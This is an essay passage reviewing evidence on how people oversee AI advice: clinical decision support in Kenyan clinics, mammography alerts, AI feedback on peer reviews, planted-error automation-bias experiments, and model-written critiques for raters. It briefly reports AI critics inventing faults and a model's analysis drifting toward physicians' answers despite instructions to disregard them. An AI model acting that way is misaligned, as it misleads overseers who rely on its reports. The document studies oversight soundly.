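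OpenAI had an interest in the result. It funded the study, supplied the model, selected the physicians, and helped analyze and report the findings. Several of its employees co-wrote the paper. Random assignment and blinded ratings limited the scope for bias, but an independent trial was still desirable.

### Persuading clinicians to respond

At first many clinicians ignored the red alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", where at least one part of the visit was still red at its last check. In the first weeks that share was 35–40% in both groups, so seeing the alerts made little difference.

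In March, Penda began a campaign to change this. Respected colleagues explained the tool and coached others, training sessions presented cases in which an alert had improved care, and each clinician learned how their left-in-red rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which was not statistically significant, and 12.7% in the main period.

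Korom and colleagues are probably right to credit the campaign for much of this, but Penda had also fixed technical faults in the first month. Alerts had arrived slowly, and red ones had not always been visible. A clinician who never sees an alert can't be usefully described as deferring too little, and training would not help.

The left-in-red rate has a weakness as a target, because it depends on the model's own assessment of the clinician's work. A clinician could lower it by accepting bad advice or by adding a sentence just to change the model's rating. The physicians' ratings provide a partial check on whether the colours corresponded to real errors. The table shows how often the physicians found an error, by the last colour that AI Consult gave (or would have given) for that part of the visit.

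| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| **History** | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| **Tests** | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| **Diagnosis** | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| **Treatment** | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The final colours helped predict errors in diagnosis and treatment. Diagnoses that ended in red were more than twice as likely to contain an error as those that ended in green, although physicians found no error in over half of the red cases. A third of the treatments that ended in green also contained an error. For tests, the colours did not help predict errors, so clinicians had no reason to give a red alert more weight than a green tick. Penda nevertheless counted a red for tests the same as any other red in its target.

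Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which the first check of any part was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. The clinicians with the tool may have learned better medicine, or merely how to write in ways that avoid alerts. The fall in physician-rated errors suggests that they learned at least some better medicine.

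Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool and 4.3% of those treated without it said they were not feeling better. Chance could explain this difference, and only about 40% of patients answered. Patients' reactions are also a doubtful measure of correct treatment. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because many people are satisfied when they leave with a prescription.

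### The 2026 randomised trial

In a trial designed to measure patient outcomes, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no part in designing or analysing the trial.

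The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients, and physicians who did not know which group a patient was in reviewed the reported events. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, however, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). For an event this rare, that means about 23% fewer failures with the tool. The interval runs from roughly 45% fewer to 8% more, so the trial did not establish any effect.

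The raw rates slightly favour the control group and the adjusted ratio favours AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but it can occur when the two groups are spread unevenly over clinics with different failure rates. In this invented example, the tool cuts failures by a quarter in both clinics:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinic with sicker patients** | 60 of 2,000 fail (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 fail (4.0%) |
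| **Clinic with healthier patients** | 9 of 1,000 fail (0.9%) | 24 of 2,000 fail (1.2%) |
| **Both clinics** | 69 of 3,000 fail (2.3%) | 64 of 3,000 fail (2.1%) |

In the example, the combined rate is higher with the tool only because more of its patients came from the clinic with sicker people. The real groups were also uneven. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group and 9% of the controls, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw comparison was biased against the tool. Differences between individual clinicians could have had the same effect. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it depends on a statistical model and is still compatible with no benefit.

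The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The timing may also have hidden some of the effect, because the trial began in the same network four days after the 2025 rollout ended. Unless the trial kept the rollout's group assignments, some clinicians in its control group had just spent weeks using AI Consult and may have retained what they learned.

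The clinicians' recorded decisions did improve. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were 74% higher with AI Consult for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. These ratings again came from the notes, into which clinicians could copy the model's suggestions. Narrower measures of prescribing changed little. Among the 315 patients with a fever whose prescriptions the researchers examined, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

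Diagnoses could improve without changing the failure rate because about 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, so a better plan had few chances to change the outcome. Other benefits would appear too late for the trial to measure. For example, a patient with untreated anaemia may feel no worse after two weeks. The trial therefore supports the claim that corrections improved what clinicians wrote down, and probably what they decided, but does not establish whether patients were healthier as a result.

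### What clinicians did with the red alerts

The trial's physicians also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They rated 91.8% safe and appropriate (49.4% definitely and 42.4% mostly), 4.0% neutral, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6%.

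These figures are strong evidence of under-deference. Clinicians refused 232 pieces of advice outright, and even if these included every neutral or unsafe piece, at least 150 were safe and appropriate. In at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses, the clinician followed the advice at least partly, which means that many clinicians apparently acted on an alert but did not do enough.

The figures still do not give a rate of under-deference, because that requires the clinician's original decision to have been wrong, and advice can be safe and appropriate without correcting an error. For example, a suggestion to ask about allergies may be sensible even if the prescription is fine. Njeri told NPR that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time, although they were seldom wrong. If other clinicians had the same experience, some refusals were a reasonable way to save time in a crowded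 clinic.

The clinician also knew things that the notes left out. One clinician in the 2025 study complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient vomited everything. That reason was in the notes, but a clinician may also know, without recording it, that the patient cannot afford a test or has already refused it. Physicians who review the record later may call the decision to skip the test unjustified because, like the model, they lack that information.

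Over-deference is even harder to assess from these numbers. Only 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice were unsafe or inappropriate, and the published totals do not show how often clinicians followed that advice. A clinician who followed every alert would have done very well on the 918 safe and appropriate pieces of advice, despite also following all 42 bad ones. Measuring how people respond to bad advice takes many more cases of it, so other researchers deliberately supply wrong advice.

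The two deaths in the 2025 safety reports show why ignored alerts still matter. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician did not have the tool, though the silent version had raised several red alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose clinician had the tool. AI Consult recommended oxygen, but this was in the early weeks, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alert. Penda's reviewers judged that both deaths might have been preventable. They found no reports of the tool's advice creating a new danger.

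### A safety net for mammograms

Corrections are easier to check in breast screening, because a biopsy can confirm a cancer. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a German system in the PRAIM project, which covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

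The system includes a "safety net" alert. A radiologist first reads the mammogram without seeing where the AI suspects cancer, so the alert can't influence that reading. The alert appears only if the radiologist calls the mammogram normal and the AI rates it highly suspicious. It marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider.

| Among 260,739 women screened with AI support | Number |
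|---|---|
| **AI score high enough for an alert** | 3,959 |
| **Alert shown after a radiologist's normal reading** | 2,233 |
| **Radiologist accepted the alert** | 1,077 |
| **Woman recalled after an accepted alert** | 541 |
| **Cancer found** | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, and 19% of the accepted alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Accepting an alert was sensible even though most accepted alerts were false alarms, because missing a cancer is far worse than reviewing a mammogram again. Accepted alerts went to a conference, which dismissed about half of the false alarms before the woman had any further tests.

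Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts, but nobody yet knows whether they were right to reject the other 1,156 or missed many cancers by doing so. The rejected alerts led to no further tests, so any cancers in those women will emerge only at later screenings or when symptoms appear. Eisemann and colleagues plan to examine the rejected alerts after two to three years.

The system also tags the least suspicious mammograms as normal. Radiologists overruled this tag to recall 1,905 women and found 20 cancers, a rate of about 1%, compared with 38% for recalls after an accepted alert. This difference comes largely from the thresholds. The developers set the normal tag so that it would rarely cover a cancer, and set the safety net to respond to only about 1.5% of examinations. At Penda, nearly half of visits had at least one part that was rated red on its first check. Penda's clinicians also made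 far more errors for the AI to catch, but radiologists who rarely see an alert have more reason and more time to look closely. The radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations with a safety-net alert and 16 seconds on those with a normal tag.

Overall, screening with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. But PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software, and some preferred it for cases it had already tagged as normal. The researchers corrected for this statistically and the result held up in many checks, but some bias could remain. Part of the increase in detection came from cancers still confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never have caused harm.

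### When only the AI objects

Radiologists seem to want stronger grounds for a recall when the suspicion comes only from an AI. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, a conference reviewed every mammogram flagged by either of two radiologists or an AI. It recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist alone but only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*. Yet Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that recalls prompted by the AI were more likely to reveal cancer.

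A German study with 15,356 women found a similar pattern. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added an AI as a third independent reader and sent every mammogram that it flagged to the conference. Subtracting the totals they report for different combinations of readers gives these figures:

| Who flagged the mammogram | Reviewed at the conference | Recalled | Cancers found |
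|---|---|---|---|
| **AI only** | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 (6.7% of recalls) |
| **One or both radiologists only** | 1,041 | 414 (40%) | 13 (3.1% of recalls) |
| **AI and at least one radiologist** | 362 | 275 (76%) | 92 (33% of recalls) |

The radiologists recalled a much smaller share of the women flagged only by the AI, but those recalls revealed cancer about twice as often. The radiologists may have under-deferred to the AI and dismissed some cancers along with the false alarms. Or they may have been good at recognising its false alarms, since they saw its markings during the conference and many of its flags came from tiny calcium deposits that proved harmless. The number of cancers is too small to rule out chance, and only later screening can show what the radiologists missed at the conference.

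AI-only and human-only flags were about equally likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis (1.2% each). But all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a less aggressive type, while the 13 it missed included four triple-negative cancers, which tend to grow fast. An overseer who weighs errors by the harm they do might therefore reasonably take a colleague's lone suspicion more seriously than the AI's. The clearest result, in the bottom row, is that a recall was many times more likely to reveal cancer when the AI and a radiologist independently suspected the same mammogram than when only one of them did, as one would expect from readers whose errors do not overlap much.

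### AI feedback on peer reviews

Researchers have run a much larger randomised trial on scientists who review papers for ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The conference receives thousands of papers each year, and many authors complain of vague or careless reviews. For *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) built a system that reads a paper and a finished review, then privately suggests improvements to the reviewer. It looks for vague comments, apparent misunderstandings of the paper and rude remarks. As at the German screening sites, the AI comments only after the person has given a verdict. To avoid annoying reviewers, the system removes superficial or nitpicking suggestions.

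About half of the conference's 44,831 reviews were randomly selected for feedback, and 18,946 received it. Reviewers revised 26.6% of those, compared with 9.4% of control-group reviews. They adopted 17.7% of all suggestions. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The comparison covered only reviews whose authors had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, so it shows the effect of using the feedback rather than the average effect of sending it.

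Reviewers mostly changed how they expressed their verdicts. Feedback did not significantly affect the average change in their scores or the share of papers the conference accepted. The system rarely told reviewers that they were wrong about a paper, because its designers would not tolerate invented evidence and required it to be certain of the mistake and quote the passage that proved it. This requirement limited false corrections but left most factual errors uncorrected.

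Two of the published examples show how hard it is to interpret an accepted suggestion. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system replied that the paper already reported results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3. The reviewer may have meant Llama 3 all along, or may have wanted a way to keep the objection. Another reviewer complained that a paper tested only one kind of visual task. The system suggested two questions to ask the authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. This made the review more useful, but it doesn't show that the reviewer had considered the questions. The 17.7% therefore measures uptake, not how often the AI was right.

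### Better liked and more often right

By late 2026 researchers were comparing whole reviews by AI and by people. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of 124 papers with 134 unusually good human reviews of the same papers, from a service that pays its reviewers well. Former journal editors and GPT‑5.5, a model from a different company, judged the reviews blind and preferred the AI's by wide margins on every criterion. King and Worthington also checked each review's claims against the paper, and the rate of incorrect claims in the AI's reviews was about a third of the rate in the human reviews.

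These results measure different things. A preference shows which review a reader finds more impressive, and readers may prefer a well-written review that is wrong about the paper. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that AI judges may favour AI reviews because the models think alike, and that editors who have not studied a paper closely cannot judge the scientific depth of a review. King and Worthington had anticipated part of this, and rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether style explained the result. But the objection about editors is a good one, because an editor who has not studied the paper, like Goldman's novice, must judge the experts by how they argue.

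The count of incorrect claims is better evidence for an overseer deciding whether to believe a criticism, but it has limits. If an AI review makes three times as many claims as a human one, with a third of the error rate, it contains the same number of false claims. A criticism can also be true but unimportant. Li describes a survey of authors at AAAI‑26, a conference that added an AI review to the human reviews of about 23,000 papers. They preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones, but said the AI reviews' main faults were weak judgement of the big picture, nitpicking and verbosity. In another study that Li cites, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. Li concedes that authors are not neutral, since they may favour whichever review requires less work from them.

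A more informative method is to have experts judge each criticism separately. *CMU Paper Reviewer* used this method to build a test of 78 papers. On that test, 95.5% of its system's comments counted as good, compared with 59.8% and 57.6% for two rivals. But its system made only 4.7 comments per paper, while the rivals made 11.1 and 18.6. That works out to about 4.5 good comments per paper from its system and 10.7 from the rival with the most comments, which also made nearly eight poor ones.

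The better choice depends on whether the author has to answer the poor comments. An author who can ignore them may prefer the longer list. Li worries mainly about journals, where authors must answer every point in writing, and he recalls a paper on which an AI reviewer made more than 30 comments.

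## Experiments that give experts wrong advice

Field trials like those of AI Consult contain too little bad advice to show how experts respond to it, so some researchers write the bad advice themselves. They take cases with known answers, decide in advance which of the AI's recommendations will be wrong, and count how often experts follow the wrong ones. This directly measures accuracy where the model is wrong.

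These experiments are less realistic than field trials. In most of them, a quarter to a half of the advice is wrong, far more than a clinic would tolerate. Frequent errors give participants more chances to become suspicious, so people might catch a smaller share of the errors in a system that seldom makes them. Planted errors can also be easier to spot than real ones because they are cruder, or more misleading if the researchers chose them for plausibility. The results are therefore a better guide to what misleads experts than to how often experts will be misled. They go out of date more slowly than tests of a particular model, though, because the researchers decided what the AI would recommend.

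### A heart-sound AI that stopped working

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) played 40 recorded heart sounds to 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students, who had to call each one normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI assisting them had been 96% accurate in testing, but had set its recommendations by hand so that its accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0% over four blocks of ten sounds. In the last block, each sound also came with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that the system was malfunctioning.

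The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone would have done. In the other three they did better than the AI, but worse than people judging the same sounds without it. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so 58% is their accuracy when the AI is wrong. Random guessing would have scored 50%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

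Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected the second group to resist wrong advice better, but in the last block it scored 52%, against 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. The second group's initial answers had not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so its low final score reflects over-deference in the strict sense.

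A participant who believed the 96% figure had good reason to defer to the AI, at least at first. If the participant alone judges 75% of the sounds correctly, and the AI's errors are independent of theirs, the two should disagree on 27 sounds in 100. The AI should be right on 24 of those, or 89%. In the last block, where the AI is always wrong, they disagree whenever the participant is right, which is on 75 sounds in 100. A participant who sees disagreements jump from about three sounds in ten to seven or eight can tell that something has changed, but not whether the AI has got worse or they have.

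Many participants apparently blamed themselves. In the group that answered first, confidence in their initial answers had dropped by the third block, while trust in the AI dropped clearly only by the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led people to question their own judgement instead of the AI's. This might also explain why answering first did not protect anyone. Someone who commits to "normal" and then reads "abnormal" for one sound after another can see much more clearly that the AI is contradicting them than someone who sees the recommendation before listening.

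Part of the difference may be chance. The pattern over the four blocks differed significantly between the two groups, but the gap in the last block was little more than one heart sound in ten, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 27 points, calculated from the published spread of scores. It is safer to conclude that answering first failed to help than that it did harm. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the AI's errors in the last block from the effect of the mismatched pictures.

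People notice an AI's errors more readily in some other tasks. In a classification experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 81.6% of participants said afterwards that they had detected errors, as did 93% of those warned that the AI could err. But it is easier to notice that an AI sometimes makes mistakes than to notice that it is making more of them. Participants who accepted more of the wrong advice also tended to rate the AI as more helpful, so asking overseers whether a corrector helps them is a poor way to find out. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports that physicians, despite their training, also struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

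### What experience protects against

Experience made no difference in the heart-sound trial, where nearly half of the participants had none, but it mattered a good deal in an earlier experiment on mammograms. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience.

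A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers at the same three levels of experience rate brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong | Scans rated unremarkable without AI | The same scans rated unremarkable with a false AI finding |
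|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The three groups of mammogram readers performed almost identically when the AI's suggestion was right, and experience helped only when the suggestion was wrong. A hospital that tested its AI-assisted radiologists mainly on cases the AI gets right would therefore see no reason to prefer the experienced ones.

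How much this matters in practice depends on the AI's error rate. The figures for the very experienced readers imply an overall accuracy of about 71% with an AI that is wrong 30% of the time, and just over 80% with one that is wrong 5% of the time. The second estimate assumes that an error is no more likely to mislead readers when errors are rare, which is doubtful.

The most experienced readers of brain scans were not misled at all on this measure, though each figure is based on only 30 readings. The false findings included harmless variations in the blood vessels, such as a funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off. A specialist has seen many of these and can dismiss one by looking at the marked spot, whereas a suggested BI-RADS rating doesn't give the reader anything that specific to check.

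Wrong advice can also mislead experts by drawing their attention away from the evidence. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. Readers fixated on the cancers less often and for less time. A radiologist who never looks properly at a tumour forms no verdict that could conflict with the AI's, so a rule for settling disagreements would not help.

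Expertise also seems to offer some protection against fluent explanations. According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, researchers gave nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, a dermatology AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, a pattern physicians did not show.

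### Wrong advice from a language model

Physicians can follow a language model's wrong advice even after training in how to evaluate such models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore GPT‑4o's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

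Blinded physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning, which averaged 84.9% with sound recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set. These averages include the three cases on which both groups received sound advice. If the harm was confined to the other three, the adjusted loss on those was about 28 points.

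Not all of that loss is over-deference, because the comparison group had good advice on the same three cases. The loss also includes physicians who missed a diagnosis with bad advice but would have missed it alone too. Separating them from the physicians whom the advice misled would require either a group that worked without AI or a record of what each physician thought before seeing the advice. The heart-sound trial had such a record for the participants who answered first.

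A larger trial from 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. It gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT‑5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark. Three language models from other families had rated the accuracy of each recommendation, and the same physicians saw those ratings summarised as a number and a traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

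The traffic light probably contributed more to the result than the benchmark figure, since a general accuracy figure cannot identify which recommendations to doubt, but the trial did not test the two separately. The result may also overstate how well the traffic light works. The researchers introduced the errors, so the other models had no special tendency to share them. Those models may be more likely to share a language model's own mistakes, in which case the light may stay green when the advice is wrong.

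### Answering before looking

People are often advised to judge first and look at the AI's answer afterwards. The German mammography safety net works in that order. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think for themselves before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps with 199 online workers who had no special expertise. The workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three quarters of the meals.

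Some workers saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient. The column for meals on which the AI was right is estimated from the other two columns.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | about 40% | 49% | 42% |
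| **Suggestion shown at once** | about 72% | 8% | 56% |
| **Any of the three forcing steps** | about 67% | 27% | 57% |

The forcing steps reduced over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, workers given a forcing step followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion at once. But they also appear to have rejected more good suggestions. Their accuracy was 19 points higher on meals where the AI was wrong and about five points lower where it was right. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, overall accuracy hardly changed. Answering first worked no better or worse than clicking or waiting.

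*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 physicians without planting any errors. The physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT‑4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before they saw it and 82% afterwards. The three-point difference between the final scores could be chance, and the trial was too small to detect it reliably. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most for the patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1 to 16).

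These two results are consistent if answering first makes people rely less on the AI. That helps where the AI is wrong and hurts where it is right, so the net effect depends on how much better the AI is than the people using it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI averaged 87% by itself, well above the physicians' 75%, and relying on it less hurt their performance. Even so, the AI sometimes made physicians' answers worse. Among those who answered first, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

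The heart-sound result does not fit this account. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so anything that made participants rely on it less should have raised their scores. Perhaps the meal workers could settle a disagreement by looking. Someone who had already noticed the rice could see that the AI's list of ingredients left it out, but a physician who has heard no murmur and then reads "abnormal" can only replay the recording. If so, a first answer protects the overseer only if they can go back to the evidence that supports it. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this, including who took part and what they had heard about the AI's accuracy.

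The trial by Everett and colleagues also exposed a mistake in the usual way of answering first. Physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the model's analysis drifted towards those answers even though it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the physician went first and 3% of those where the AI did. Such a second opinion is less useful because some of the agreement comes from the model having seen the physician's answer. An overseer who wants to answer first should write down their answer and keep it from the model until the model has given its own.

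### Too little weight and too much

Radiologists in the mammography experiments followed a lot of wrong advice. But Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists give an AI's predictions too little weight. Seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average in their experiment, although contextual information about the patient, which the AI did not have, did.

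The two findings are compatible. Suppose the 70% overseer from earlier has 34 disputes with the 90% corrector, the corrector is right in 27 of them, and the overseer defers in a random half. The overseer then leaves 13 or 14 of its errors uncorrected and gives up three or four correct verdicts, so on the whole it defers too little. But a researcher who looked only at the disputes where the corrector was wrong would see the overseer give up half of its correct verdicts, and would call this over-reliance. Planted errors can show that experts follow wrong advice, though whether they follow advice too much also depends on how often the advice is right.

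Agarwal and colleagues also find that radiologists mistakenly treat the AI's prediction as statistically independent of their own reading. Both interpret the same image, so the same faint shadow can mislead both. In the earlier table of independent and shared errors, when the two parties agree, they are right 95% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 89% of the time if they share more of them. A radiologist who assumes independence is therefore too confident when the AI agrees.

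In a dispute, the same assumption makes the weaker party too stubborn. If an overseer needs to be 85% sure that a correction is right before accepting it, and expects the corrector to be right in 79% of disputes when shared errors make the true figure 92%, it will refuse corrections it should accept. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to have either a radiologist or the AI handle each case alone than to show the radiologist the AI's prediction.

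Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found underweighting outside radiology too, in an online fact-checking task. It came largely from participants' overconfidence in their own information. Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A person can thus rely too much on an AI's prediction when deciding how carefully to look, and still give that prediction too little weight in the final judgment.

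### The same mark from a colleague or an AI

If an overseer can see from the evidence that a recommendation is wrong, it should not matter who made it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list stating which were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where one answer was correct and the fair mark was 2. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the suggested mark came from either a colleague or an AI. The teachers then gave their own marks.

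| | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggestion three points too harsh** | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| **Suggestion three points too lenient** | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less fully when they believed it came from an AI. Adjusted for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.3 points, or 22%. With the lenient mark, the label made no significant difference. The teachers had the same exercise and list under both labels, so the label alone caused the extra deference to the harsh mark. In ordinary work, a label can give the overseer useful evidence about the source's record, but here the list made that record irrelevant.

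The effect of the label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or described themselves as good with technology. It was close to zero among their counterparts, although the differences between groups are uncertain. If the differences are real, a school that picks its most enthusiastic AI users to check an AI's marking may be choosing the teachers least likely to correct it.

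Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. Their data make that explanation doubtful, because teachers on average rated the human grader as more able than the AI, whether the mark was harsh or lenient. Teachers also gave these ratings after marking, so some may have rated the AI in a way that justified the marks they had just given.

The label also accounts for only a small part of the remaining error. Even when teachers believed a colleague had given the harsh mark, their own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair one, nearly half of the original three-point error. Some teachers may have been reluctant to move far from a mark already on the page, and others may have judged the work differently from the list. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because every teacher saw a suggested mark.

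## People rating AI outputs with AI help

In those experiments, researchers planted the errors that the teachers and physicians faced. People who rate AI outputs face a model's own mistakes, and their help usually comes from a similar model, which may have the same blind spot.

### Critiques that find more faults

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI language models to criticise summaries. In one example, the king in a story turns out to be "Minecraft Steve". A summary gave the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the setting is a video game. Raters who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more faults than raters who worked alone. They also found the intended fault 50% more often in summaries that people had written to be misleading.

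A count of faults can't show how often a critique turned a rater against a good summary. The researchers made the model write a critique even when the summary was perfect, although it also gave scores that a developer could use to help filter out baseless objections. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their ability to critique showed no clear sign of catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad ones. A model may therefore detect a flaw it can't put into words, so the lack of a convincing critique is only weak evidence that an answer is sound.

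McAleese and colleagues also counted invented faults. Their contractors edited draft critiques from CriticGPT, often deleting comments and less often adding their own. The edited critiques were more complete than those contractors wrote unaided, but no more complete than CriticGPT's originals. They contained fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than the originals, though more than purely human critiques did. The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing some of the false corrections. A critic that makes more points catches more real bugs but also invents more. The researchers could shift that balance by favouring longer or shorter critiques, but they did not know which balance would help raters most.

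### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured what happens when the help is wrong. They asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to fool readers, and half were true. Some workers saw ten passages from Wikipedia, some saw a verdict and short explanation that ChatGPT had based on those passages, and others saw both or neither. ChatGPT, then running on GPT‑3.5, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

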